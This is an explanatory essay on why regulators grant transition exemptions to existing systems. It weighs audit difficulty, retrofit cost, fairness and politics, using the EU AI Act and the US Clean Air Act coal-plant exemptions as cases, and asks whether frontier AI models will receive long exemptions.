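# Why regulators grant the longest exemptions to the hardest-to-audit systems, and whether frontier AI will get them

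## What a transition exemption is and how exemptions can be compared

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, has required banks in the European Union that install new cash machines to choose ones that people with disabilities can use. The act's requirements apply to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Accessibility requirements for products and services* (2019). Chapter XI of the act, *Delegated acts, implementing powers and final provisions*, lets member states allow machines already in use before that date to stay in use for up to 20 years from the day they entered service.

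Almost every new rule raises the question of how to treat things that already exist. Even a rule that applies only to the future affects them. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. A tax change made after the first year still affects twenty-nine of the thirty, even if it applies only to later years. Lawmakers can apply the new rule to existing and new things equally, compensate those who lose by it, or excuse them from it. A transition exemption is any rule that lets an existing system escape a new requirement, temporarily or permanently. A "system" here may be a machine, a power plant, a database or an AI model.

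Some of these exemptions are short. The EU's AI Act gave providers of existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video four months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with a requirement to mark the output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. Others are very long, such as the one American coal plants have had for decades. The long ones often seem to go to systems that are old, complex, widely depended on or run by the state. One explanation is that regulators spare what they cannot easily check. If so, frontier AI models, the most capable of the general-purpose models, would be strong candidates for long exemptions, because outsiders find them very hard to check. But coal plants and government databases differ from other systems in several ways at once, and any of those differences might explain their long exemptions.

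### The forms relief can take

The simplest form of relief is a later start date for everyone. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to delay the duties on high-risk AI systems, which are systems that face strict obligations because of their safety role or because they have a listed use, such as hiring, credit or border control. The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, moves the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and sets August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A delay is not in itself a transition exemption, because new systems gain as much from it as old ones, but it can enlarge one. The act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, so the later start gives systems at least sixteen more months to qualify.

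Grandfathering excuses a system because it existed before a cut-off date. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, treats it as the most common case of a wider practice, setting stricter standards for things that enter service later. He finds the practice throughout American law on air, water, waste, workplace safety, cars and buildings. Grandfathering may have an end date. For example, providers of general-purpose AI models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, set no end date when it left existing coal plants outside federal limits on some of the most common pollutants. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) found that the exemption was still doing harm more than four decades later.

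A modification trigger ends an exemption once the owner changes the system significantly. The Clean Air Act's trigger, which the National Academies quote, is "any physical change, or change in the method of operation" that increases emissions. Routine maintenance does not count (Environmental Law Reporter, 2016), so an owner can lengthen an exemption by arguing that a change is routine maintenance.

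A waiver is relief that an agency grants case by case. For instance, after a major disaster, a US federal agency that runs an assistance programme may drop administrative conditions when a state or local authority asks. This example comes from *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure.

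Exclusion from scope keeps a whole category outside the law, including its future members. For example, according to the text in the legal archive ETO AGORA, the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Under tolerated non-compliance, a rule stays in force but supervisors do not penalise those who fail to comply. Suppose an American water utility fails to test its water on time. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) reports that the regulator typically responds first with a warning letter, a telephone call or a visit. If the failure continues and no penalty follows, the utility is effectively exempt.

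Tolerance is closer to a formal exemption than it looks. Shavell (2008) defines grandfathering as "permitting noncompliance". ACUS separates the two by timing, because an agency grants a waiver or exemption in advance but declines to enforce after a violation has happened. The timing matters to an operator, who can plan around a legal exemption but has to guess how long a supervisor will tolerate noncompliance. Masur and Nash count compensation as transition relief alongside grandfathering, but it differs from an exemption because a firm paid to give up an activity has not escaped the requirement.

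### Four properties that "hard to regulate" runs together

Someone may call a system hard to regulate because it has a high retrofit cost, the cost of bringing an existing system up to a new standard. Stavins notes that, in the short term, fitting pollution controls while building a plant is frequently cheaper than adding them to an old one. Even on a new power plant, scrubbers, the devices that clean exhaust gas, can cost upwards of $100 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. But a high retrofit cost does not make a system hard to check, since an inspector can see whether a plant has a scrubber.

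An audit is a check, by someone other than a system's operator, of whether the system meets a requirement. It can be difficult even when the requirement is easy to meet. A software company, for example, might fix a fault in an afternoon and still have no way to prove to a regulator that the fault is gone.

Dependence is about who would suffer if the system stopped. In the standard theory of regulation, as Konisky and Teodoro describe it, a firm that keeps breaking the rules can lose its place in the market to one that will comply. That threat no longer works when the offender is the only supplier of an essential service. For example, a regulator may be unable to close a city's water system even when it knows exactly what is wrong with it.

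State operation creates its own difficulties for regulators. Managers of a public agency need political support to fund compliance, and a fine on the agency falls on the public that the regulator is meant to protect. Konisky and Teodoro tested the effects using American records covering 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies broke the rules more often than private ones, and regulators were less likely to punish them severely. Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance and 20 percent more likely to have committed high-priority violations.

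The theory behind that study assumes that the regulator has complete information about who complies, so leniency towards public bodies in the model does not come from difficulty in auditing them. One of the older cases that Konisky and Teodoro review is similar. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted environmental law over its Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative and court battles, and then obtained an exemption through legislation. The courts had by then examined the matter at length, so lack of information can hardly have been the obstacle to enforcement.

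In practice, the four properties tend to occur together. A government database that border guards use every day is probably expensive to rebuild, hard for an outsider to inspect, indispensable and state-run. A long exemption for such a database fits every explanation equally well. Konisky and Teodoro addressed a similar problem by comparing public with private hospitals and public with private power plants, which kept the service roughly constant while ownership varied. Researchers studying transition exemptions seldom have such closely matched pairs.

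### What makes an audit hard

Sometimes there is no agreed test for compliance. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, citing in the amending regulation the late arrival of technical standards, common specifications and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. If there is no standard, two competent auditors can examine the same system and reach different verdicts without either being clearly wrong.

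Sometimes a test exists, but the auditor cannot get access to the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to what the companies keep private. When assessors do see private material, the developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns about it. Access depends partly on the law, which a legislature can change. For example, the July 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to give access to their systems and explain them.

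Missing records are harder to fix. An auditor checking how a system behaved last year depends on records made at the time. The water utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data averaged 0.69 failures a year to sample, analyse or report, and 0.15 breaches of the health standards. The first figure affects the second, because a utility that does not test its water will not find contamination. A law can require records from now on, but it cannot recreate the design documents of a program whose developers retired twenty years ago.

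Finally, a system's behaviour may vary between checks. A boiler that passes on Monday will very likely pass on Tuesday, but the amending regulation lists unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness among the risks specific to AI. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently as technology and commercial practice evolve. Certifying one version may therefore provide little evidence about how the next will behave.

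Of these four obstacles, only missing records clearly become a bigger problem as a system ages. A missing standard or a lack of access hampers the audit of a new system just as much as that of an old one. Difficulty of audit can therefore explain why a legislature delays a rule for everyone more easily than it can explain why the legislature exempts old systems and applies the rule to new ones. It can explain such grandfathering only if existing systems are harder to audit than their replacements.

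### How to measure the length of an exemption

An exemption's length is the time from the day the rule starts to apply to the day the exemption ends. This is often shorter than the stated figure. The accessibility rules, for example, allow existing cash machines up to twenty years from when they entered service. A machine that entered service in 2015 must comply or be removed by 2035 at the latest, ten years after the rules began. Only a machine installed just before the cut-off date gets nearly twenty years.

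This measure can mislead when the start date moves. Existing high-risk AI systems intended for public authorities must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030. The rules were originally due to start in August 2026, which made the exemption four years long. For the listed uses, they now start in December 2027, so the exemption has shrunk to two years and eight months, even though the compliance date for existing systems has not changed. Any comparison should record a general delay alongside the exemption, because otherwise a postponement will make the rules look stricter.

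An exemption without an end date counts as the longest, because the law sets no date by which the owner must act. Waiting for the exempt equipment to wear out can take decades. The Environmental Law Reporter describes coal plants that seemed close to the end of their useful lives in 1970 and were still running 45 years later. The exemption was part of the reason, since it made keeping an old plant cheaper than building a new one.

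Exemptions are harder to rank by length when modifying the system ends them. Coal plants can run for years without a change that triggers the rule, whereas the owner of an AI system may want to alter it every few months. The same open-ended exemption could therefore last decades for a coal plant and less than a year for an AI system. A fair comparison gives both the legal length, which the legislature granted, and the actual length, which the owner got, where both are known. Tolerated non-compliance has only an actual length, measured from the start of the rule until supervisors begin to penalise violations. Exclusion from scope does not belong in the ranking because it does not depend on the system's age.

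Two exemptions of equal length can also differ in breadth, with one covering a shrinking stock of systems and the other a growing one. The accessibility rule exempts individual machines, each with its own date of entry into service. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems by type and model, so a provider that lawfully placed one unit on the market before the cut-off date may keep supplying more units as long as the design stays the same.

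### A hypothesis that could fail

The hypothesis is that, among existing systems facing the same new requirement, those that are harder to audit receive longer exemptions, even when retrofit cost, dependence and state operation are about equal. Without holding these three factors roughly equal, any long exemption for a complicated old system would seem to confirm the hypothesis.

Several findings would count against the claim that harder-to-audit systems get longer exemptions. Easily audited systems might receive open-ended exemptions as readily as opaque ones do. Systems that are very hard to audit might get short exemptions, or none. Or a link between audit difficulty and length might disappear when we compare systems that cost about the same to change. If retrofit cost is the real explanation, exemptions should last about as long as the equipment does. The accessibility rule, which lets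 a terminal stay in use until the end of its "economically useful life", is consistent with this. If the explanation is dependence, exemptions should go to systems that have no substitute, whether they are publicly or privately owned. If it is political bargaining, length should depend on the owners rather than the system, with long exemptions wherever existing owners are well organised and, as Stavins argues, gain from rules that burden newcomers.

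Even a strong correlation between long exemptions and difficulty of auditing could mislead, because long exemptions may themselves make systems hard to audit. An exempt system often doesn't have to keep the records or undergo the tests that the new rule requires of others. After twenty years without those records and tests, it will be hard to audit.

Coal plants and old cash machines attract attention because their exemptions are long. A set of cases chosen for that reason cannot prove that difficulty of audit lengthens exemptions, since it leaves out the opaque systems that had to comply at once and the transparent ones that nobody wrote about. Research on how governments regulate other public bodies long had the same problem. Konisky and Teodoro found that it consisted almost entirely of case studies, most often of the Tennessee Valley Authority, so they used records of virtually every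 regulated facility of the kinds they studied. No comparable register of transition exemptions exists. Individual cases can still rule out some claims. One open-ended exemption for a system that any inspector could check is enough to show that a system need not be hard to audit to get the longest kind of relief.

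## The arguments for and against sparing existing systems

Even easily inspected coal plants got an exemption with no end date, so lawmakers must have reasons other than audit difficulty for sparing existing systems. Stavins discusses efficiency, fairness and politics. Changing an old system can cost more than building a new one to the same standard. Owners who invested under the old law seem to deserve some protection. Existing owners also lobby, while the future owners of unbuilt systems are not represented. Another explanation is that often only the operator knows what a change would cost, and a regulator who cannot audit the system cannot test the operator's claim. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of exemptions.

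### When keeping the old equipment costs less

The efficiency argument compares the cost of a change with the protection it adds to what a system already provides. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, imagines a firm that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better and cheaper model came out. A new factory should install the new model. If the firm switches, it pays the full price of a second scrubber, but society gains only the new model's improvement over the old one.

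In Shavell's model, owners choose a safety device before anyone knows how harmful their activity is. Suppose an owner's device leaves a 7 percent risk of an accident, and the owner later learns that an accident would cost $700,000. A new device would cut the risk to 5 percent, lowering the expected harm from $49,000 to $35,000. That $14,000 reduction is less than the new device's $20,000 price, so the owner should keep the old one. In general, an owner should keep the old device when p₁h ≤ c + p₂h, where h is the cost of an accident, p₁ and p₂ are the risks with the old and new devices, and c is the price of the new one.

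Other costs can reverse the result. Removing the old device and refitting the plant makes a change more expensive. Savings on maintenance, or money from selling the old device, make it cheaper. Shavell works through several combinations:

| Situation | Net cost of changing | Expected harm avoided | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident costs $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Exempt |
| The same, but the old device needs $9,000 of maintenance | $11,000 | $14,000 | Require the change |
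| The same, but the old device would sell for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | Require the change |
| Accident costs $900,000 and a better device costs $22,000 | $22,000 | $27,000 | Require the change |
| The same, but refitting the plant costs $8,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 | Exempt |
| The same, but a renovation cuts the refitting cost to $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | Require the change |

The cost of refitting matters most for owners who never installed any device. A new device would bring its full benefit in their factories, as it would in a new one, but they may have to rebuild an old factory around the device, whereas the builders of a new factory can include it in the design.

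If efficiency explains exemptions, they should cover durable precautions but not ongoing effort. A scrubber or a trained workforce keeps reducing risk after the owner has paid for it, whereas a firm that inspects its tanks for leaks once a week can switch to three times a week at any time. Shavell knows of no grandfathering for easily changed behaviour such as driving speed. Exemptions should also be rare where compliance is cheap and the danger is serious. Building law roughly fits this pattern. A house 30 feet from the road can usually stay there after the town adopts a 50-foot rule, because moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars for a largely aesthetic gain, but owners of existing property often have to connect to a new sewer or put up safety fencing.

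An efficient exemption should end when the costs and benefits that justified it change. Old plants become more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improve, so Shavell argues that the power plants' exemption should have had a time limit, or that owners should have had to show evidence for continuing it. The Clean Air Act's modification trigger also fits the theory badly, because a renovation that leaves pollution unchanged often does not set it off, even though it may be the owner's cheapest opportunity to install modern controls.

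### Legal change as an ordinary business risk

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, starts from the investor's point of view and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A factory can lose value because customers' tastes change or because the law does, and the loss is much the same to its owner. Governments normally leave investors to deal with market risk themselves, and Kaplow argues that markets also seem to handle legal risk more efficiently than government relief does.

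Kaplow (2003) compares relief from new laws to government compensation for flood losses. Owners who bear their own flood losses will build less on land that floods often. If the government compensates them, they keep the profits from dry years without bearing the flood losses, so they build too much. Relief from new laws has the same effect, because a firm that expects an exemption from future pollution rules has less reason to avoid building a plant that those rules would burden. Owners who dislike the risk can buy insurance, at a premium that rises with the amount they put at risk. Many rules also fall mainly on large companies, whose shareholders each bear only a small part of any loss.

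This argument assumes that the new law is good. Exemptions weaken a reform, which is a benefit if the reform is harmful. Kaplow states this assumption explicitly, and in 2003 denied trying to recommend particular transition rules. Some readers had taken the 1986 article that way, and Kaplow admits that this was partly because of "excessive exuberance or carelessness" in the writing.

Shavell replies that the case against relief holds only for some kinds of law. A firm that faces a pollution tax, or strict liability, which makes it pay for whatever harm it does, makes the comparison in the table for itself. It keeps the old device when that is cheaper, and an exemption would only weaken its incentive to be careful. But most regulation sets a standard that everyone must meet. A uniform standard forces some owners to make changes that cost more than they are worth, and a well-designed exemption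 spares those owners. Shavell also argues that the exemption doesn't distort earlier choices, since the regulator had already told the firm which scrubber to install.

That last step is the weakest, because it depends on the regulator controlling every choice that matters, when in practice a firm may decide where to build, how long the plant should last and whether to build at all. Shavell accepts that some firms would enter a harmful activity early to get an exemption, and concludes that grandfathering is desirable less often than the basic model implies.

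Later legal scholars argue that opponents of relief gave too little weight to how much more a retrofit can cost than building to standard, and that Shavell gave too little weight to the value of making owners anticipate stricter law. They add that both sides treated the standard for new plants as settled before asking whom to exempt, although the two decisions affect each other. A generous exemption discourages new plants, and a very strict standard for new plants achieves little if hardly anyone builds one. A milder standard for new plants, combined with a shorter exemption for existing ones, may do more good.

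### What owners may fairly expect

Many people find it unfair to apply new rules to investments made under the old ones. Kaplow finds the argument circular because owners can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments usually grant one. Their expectations therefore cannot settle whether governments should grant exemptions. Investors also know that laws, especially tax laws, change often.

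Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, adds two objections. Regulators cannot tell owners who honestly expected the law to stay the same from those who rushed to build before a new rule arrived. People who sympathize with plant owners also overlook those who had planned a plant but not begun building it, and who face the full cost of the new standard. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions without significant limits.

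Fairness makes a better case for giving owners time to recover their investment. American zoning law does this through amortisation, which *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018) describes. A town that bans billboards or adult bookshops from a district gives the existing ones a fixed period before they must go. In the ordinances the paper cites, that period ranges from thirty days for billboards to eight years for an adult business.

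The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, but most state courts have accepted amortisation. Some treat the extra time as a form of compensation. Others reason that a loss many years away reduces the property's present value too little to count as a taking. Courts in a few states, including Missouri, reject amortisation because they consider a postponed taking still a taking.

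If fairness explains exemptions, their length should depend on how much of the investment the owner has yet to recover. An owner who paid off a plant long ago would get little time, however expensive the retrofit. The same owner could get a long exemption on efficiency grounds, because then only the cost of changing now matters, not the money already spent. Fairness also implies a cut-off date near the rule's announcement, even if the rule takes effect years later, because someone who invests after the announcement can hardly claim to have relied on the old rule.

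### Why existing owners win

The political explanation is that exemptions go to owners who can organise. Stavins shows why such owners may welcome regulation. If an industry's firms are identical and can meet a pollution limit only by producing less, total output falls and the price rises. Unless the limit is very severe, the price rises above average cost and every firm earns extra profit. Normally that profit would attract new firms, whose competition would remove it. A stricter standard for new plants makes entry more expensive, so the profit can last.

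Legislators have their own reasons to agree. Workers at a plant that might close know who they are, but the people who would get jobs at its replacement don't. Putting the burden on what Stavins calls "unbuilt factories" protects existing constituents and hides the cost in the price of a large new investment. In the 1960s, for instance, Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars. Regulation tended to fall instead on future buyers of new cars, who were a much less cohesive group. Environmentalists often support strict standards for new plants too, because the standards represent at least symbolic progress.

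Owners also have a financial reason to defend their exemptions. Hsu gives the example of a 600-megawatt coal plant that costs about $600 million to build, or $750 million with full pollution controls. Exempt status for an existing plant of that size is worth at least $150 million, since adding the controls to an old plant almost certainly costs more than including them in a new one. An owner with that much at stake will pay for repairs, lawyers and lobbyists. Some scholars defend exemptions as a way to reduce wasteful lobbying, on the theory that owners who get relief stop fighting the reform, but those owners then have a reason to lobby for an extension whenever the relief is about to expire.

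Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, suggests that over-generous relief may have led to some of the worst mistakes in environmental policy. Even Shavell, whose model leaves politics out, concedes that the self-interest of existing firms may explain why there is so much grandfathering, "and perhaps too much". The remedy depends partly on who grants the relief. Kaplow warns that case-by-case decisions encourage firms to spend money on winning favours. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, note that earlier scholars had focused on when relief is justified and largely neglected which institution should decide.

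It is hard to tell at first whether an exemption exists for political or efficiency reasons, because large, durable plants are expensive to retrofit and also tend to have well-organised owners. An exemption based on efficiency would end once retrofitting became cheap, while a political one would last for as long as the owners could defend it. Political influence would also make the gap between the standards for old and new systems wider than the difference in cost can justify.

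### What the regulator cannot see

A regulator deciding whom to exempt needs every figure in Shavell's table for every owner, and the owners know many of those figures much better than the regulator does. Shavell considers a regulator who knows only the average cost of refitting. Suppose exemption is the better policy whenever refitting costs more than $10,000, and the average is $15,000. The regulator exempts everyone, including a firm that could have refitted for $5,000. If the average is instead $5,000, the regulator exempts no one, and a firm that would have to spend $20,000 is forced into a wasteful refit.

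Firms with low costs can claim to have high ones, and a regulator who cannot check has to believe all of them or none. Either choice can be wrong, so ignorance alone does not favour long exemptions. But wrongly refusing an exemption may close a plant or stop a service, and everyone will know why, while the harm from wrongly granting one is usually spread thinly and hard to trace. A cautious official therefore has good reason to believe the operators.

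A system can be easy to audit even when the cost of changing it is hidden. An inspector who can see that a plant has no scrubber may not know what fitting one would cost. But someone who has examined a system closely can better judge what changing it would involve, so giving auditors access makes both the system and the cost of changing it easier to assess.

A regulator who cannot observe the cost of compliance can use a substitute, such as how much the owner spends on alterations. Some building codes end an exemption when that spending exceeds a set share of the building's value, often half. The idea is that a large renovation makes compliance cheaper, because the walls are already open and the electricians are already there. The substitute is crude, since a factory could lose its exemption by building an expensive staff cafeteria that does not make a cleaner furnace any cheaper to install.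 An owner who knows this may not build the cafeteria. In Shavell's formal model, a cluster of firms spends exactly up to the limit.

Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing information. Serkin and Vandenbergh give the example of American cities' waste incinerators in the 1980s. Federal rules let operators without test data use their knowledge of the materials and the process to judge whether their ash was hazardous. The operators assumed it was not, which made disposal cheaper. In 1987 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, tested samples from some waste streams, found them hazardous and sent the results to operators across the country by registered mail. After that the operators could no longer rely on not knowing, although the law had not changed.

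If hidden information explains long exemptions, they should get shorter once outsiders gain access to a system or publish good estimates of what change would cost. Regulators should also make operators disclose their costs in return for relief. A pollution tax would avoid the problem, because the state would need to observe only the harm, and each firm could compare the tax with its own cost of change. But a tax doesn't help when a system's harm is itself hard to measure.

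### How an exemption prolongs what it spares

Exempting old systems can prolong their use, though the comparison so far has taken their remaining life as fixed. Stavins shows why with a simple model of machine replacement. A machine brings in a steady net revenue, NR, and costs more to maintain each year. In a competitive industry, the owner runs it until the age T at which the maintenance cost C(T) equals NR. If the government sets a stricter standard for new machines only, new machines become more expensive, and firms will buy them only if the revenue per machine rises. Old machines earn the higher revenue too, so their owners keep them running longer.

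A stricter standard for new machines can increase total pollution in the short term if new machines would have been cleaner than old ones even without the rule. Stavins notes that this "short term" can be very long for power plants and buildings. Owners may also use exempt equipment more heavily. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found this effect for American coal boilers.

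The cost of an audit can reverse the case for requiring a retrofit. Suppose a system does harm of 10 a year and has 8 years left, so its remaining harm is 80 if future costs are not discounted. A retrofit would cost 60 and remove all the harm, so compliance is worthwhile. But if the regulator can confirm that the retrofit works only through an audit that costs 30, compliance costs 90 and exemption seems better.

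That comparison assumes that an exempt system will still retire after 8 years. Replacing it would mean paying for one that meets the new standard, so the owner repairs it and keeps it running for 15 years, which brings the total harm to 150.

| Policy | Retrofit | Audit | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, with an audit | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Exemption without an end date | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
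| Exemption that ends after year 8 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

An exemption that ends after year 8 beats both alternatives. It saves the 90 that the retrofit and audit would cost and prevents the 70 of harm that the system would do in its seven extra years. Enforcing it also takes much less information, since an inspector only has to check that the system is no longer running. An owner who wants to continue past year 8 can pay for the retrofit and audit then.

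The table leaves out what the owner gains by putting off the replacement. The seven extra years would be worth having if they saved the owner more than 70. But the owner will delay for a much smaller saving, because other people bear the harm.

The audit changes the ranking here only because the decision was close. If the audit cost less than 20, or if the system caused harm of 12 a year, immediate compliance would be the cheapest of the three options. Difficulty of auditing can therefore justify a temporary exemption for a system whose harm is moderate, but it justifies no exemption when the harm is large compared with the combined cost of the retrofit and audit.

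### Announcing the end in advance

A government can set an end date long before it needs one. Serkin and Vandenbergh want utilities to keep building natural gas power plants for now, because the plants emit roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants for the same electricity. But they expect that the United States will have to stop using gas plants by about 2050 and that the owners will then demand compensation, so they propose adopting a ban now that takes effect around 2050. Ordinary amortisation starts when the government prohibits something, whereas this period would start decades earlier, while the activity is still legal, and give the owners about thirty years to recover their money.

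A plant built in 2045 would have very little time to recover its cost. Serkin and Vandenbergh therefore suggest that the government first announce the plan, later ban new plants, and finally apply the rule to every plant once the newest ones have had time to pay for themselves.

The legal argument is that the Constitution protects only reasonable expectations, and a warning changes what an investor can reasonably expect. When Montana stopped game farms from charging customers to shoot exotic animals, the owners claimed compensation, but the state's supreme court refused it because they should have known that their industry was controversial and that stricter rules were likely. Governments could create a similar record for gas plants by putting warnings in permits and land deeds. Serkin and Vandenbergh doubt that warnings alone are enough, because decades later, with billions of dollars at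 stake, the parties will dispute what investors knew, so they prefer to put the date in law.

Advance notice partly settles the argument between Kaplow and Shavell. Owners know about the stricter rule when they decide what to build, as Kaplow wants, and nobody has to scrap useful equipment early, which is Shavell's concern. Ending all exemptions on the same date also reduces the incentive to rush, because the later a system is built, the shorter its exemption. If each system instead gets a fixed number of years from entering service, as cash machines do, the exemptions for the last systems built end last.

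All this depends on the government keeping to the date. Kaplow observes that if a government repeatedly promises one policy and delivers another, people learn to ignore the promise. Congress set distant deadlines for phasing out incandescent light bulbs and switching to high-definition television. Serkin and Vandenbergh report that it postponed both when the industries resisted, although both changes eventually happened. They suggest letting utilities recover the cost of gas plants faster through electricity prices, which would leave the owners with less to lose when the date arrives, and so less reason to fight it.

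The invented example shows roughly how firm an end date has to be. If the owner has a probability p of winning an extension to year 15, the expected harm is 80 + 70p. This exceeds 90, the cost of complying with an audit, when p is greater than one in seven.

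## Old coal plants under the US Clean Air Act

The exemption for old American coal plants had no end date for owners to contest. Congress expected it to disappear as the plants wore out and closed. The plants are a useful test of whether difficulty of auditing explains long exemptions, because their most important pollutant, sulphur dioxide, is fairly easy to measure.

### Different standards for new and old boilers

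When a power station burns coal, the sulphur in it turns into sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and contributes to acid rain. The station's owner can reduce these emissions by buying low-sulphur coal, which may have to travel a long way, or by installing a scrubber, which removes 50 to 98 percent of the gas from the exhaust.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited large new boilers to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet that limit by burning cleaner coal. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires anyone building a plant or making a major change to an old one to get a permit and meet stricter limits. Large new power-station boilers also had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise produce (Bialek and colleagues' boiler study, 2022 working paper), so even those burning coal clean enough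 for the 1970 limit needed a scrubber.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the act, estimated in 2003 that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. A scrubber also makes the boiler burn about 2 percent more fuel for the same electricity. Between 2002 and 2014, applicants for new coal boiler permits waited 496 days on average.

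Power-station boilers were exempt from these requirements if construction had begun before 18 September 1978. State rules still applied to them but were generally milder.

Lawmakers expected the exemption to be short, because they thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. At a hearing on the 1977 changes, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

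The federal government has recently kept some old coal plants open even though their owners planned to close them. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, now 64 years old, was due to retire in 2025, but the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep it running, arguing that the region needed its electricity. In September 2026 a federal appeals court found no real emergency and ruled that the department had exceeded its authority (Daly, 2026, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*). Hours later the energy secretary announced another emergency order, for a plant in Centralia, Washington.

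### How an old plant can lose its exemption

New Source Review's modification trigger is meant to stop owners from avoiding the rules by endlessly renewing old plants. Suppose an owner wants to replace the worn steam tubes in a boiler built in 1965. That is a physical change, but if it counts as routine maintenance, the exemption continues. If it does not, the owner has to work out whether the plant will pollute more afterwards. A more reliable boiler may run for more hours, and so emit more per year even if it emits no more per hour. If emissions would rise significantly, the owner must get a permit and install modern controls, accept limits that keep emissions at their old level, or drop the project.

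*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes how Detroit Edison proposed in 2000 to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. The company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output to its earlier level, giving up part of the benefit of the new blades.

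"Routine maintenance" has no obvious boundary, much like the "significant changes" that end some exemptions under the EU AI Act. Every power station needs repairs, and enough repairs will eventually renew it. According to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of an entire generating unit. Inflation accounts for some of that difference, but a company would probably not spend so much on a plant it expected to close soon.

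The first major enforcement case against a power company involved Wisconsin Electric, which wanted to overhaul several coal units. The EPA decided in 1988 that the work was not routine and would extend the units' lives, and a court upheld that view in 1990. In 1992 the agency adopted a more lenient rule. An owner could now improve a plant's efficiency without losing the exemption, as long as any increase in emissions came from the improved efficiency or from growing demand for electricity.

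The EPA became stricter in the late 1990s. In 1998 it asked several companies for information about past work at their plants, and in November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven of them, along with the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. Some of the disputed work was 15 to 20 years old. The government wanted the owners to install modern pollution controls or close the plants at once, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation, or about $10 million a year. The companies called this a radical new definition of routine maintenance, but the EPA said it had not changed the rule.

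According to Bushnell and Wolfram, a rule the EPA issued in August 2003, under President George W. Bush, counted work as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in a year. At that rate, an owner could have spent the price of a whole plant in five years and kept the exemption. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

Enforcement ended many exemptions. Bialek and colleagues cite a count of 275 boilers that came under investigation between 1999 and 2015 and lost their exempt status in settlements. The law had set no end date for these boilers' exemptions, which lasted between two and four decades.

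Companies and environmental groups still disagree about how much an owner may upgrade. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a change to air permitting policy from President Trump's first term (Guillén 2026, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*). Industry had long wanted the change, arguing that the cost of complying with certain permitting rules had kept many facilities from upgrading. Environmental groups called it a loophole for major polluters. The ruling still allows lawsuits over individual cases.

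### What the exemption did to old boilers

Exempt boilers were older and smaller than regulated ones, so they would probably have run less and retired sooner under any rules. In the raw data they did run less, and more of them had retired, so a simple comparison of the two groups could miss any effect the exemption had on how long plants lasted.

Bialek and colleagues sought to separate the effect of the exemption from the effects of age and size. They assembled records of 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017, during which 542 of the boilers retired. They also built a database of state sulphur rules, because a strict state rule could impose much of the cost that the federal exemption spared an owner. They then used regressions to estimate how exempt status affected a boiler's survival, operating hours and emissions, controlling for factors including age, size, local air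 quality, state rules, fuel prices and the price of pollution permits.

New Source Review covered large power-station boilers from 1978 but most industrial boilers only from the mid-1980s or later, which helped Bialek and colleagues compare boilers of similar age under different rules. They classified each boiler by its original status, even if it later lost the exemption. Otherwise, their exempt group would have changed as the owners with the most to gain from an upgrade gave up their exemptions.

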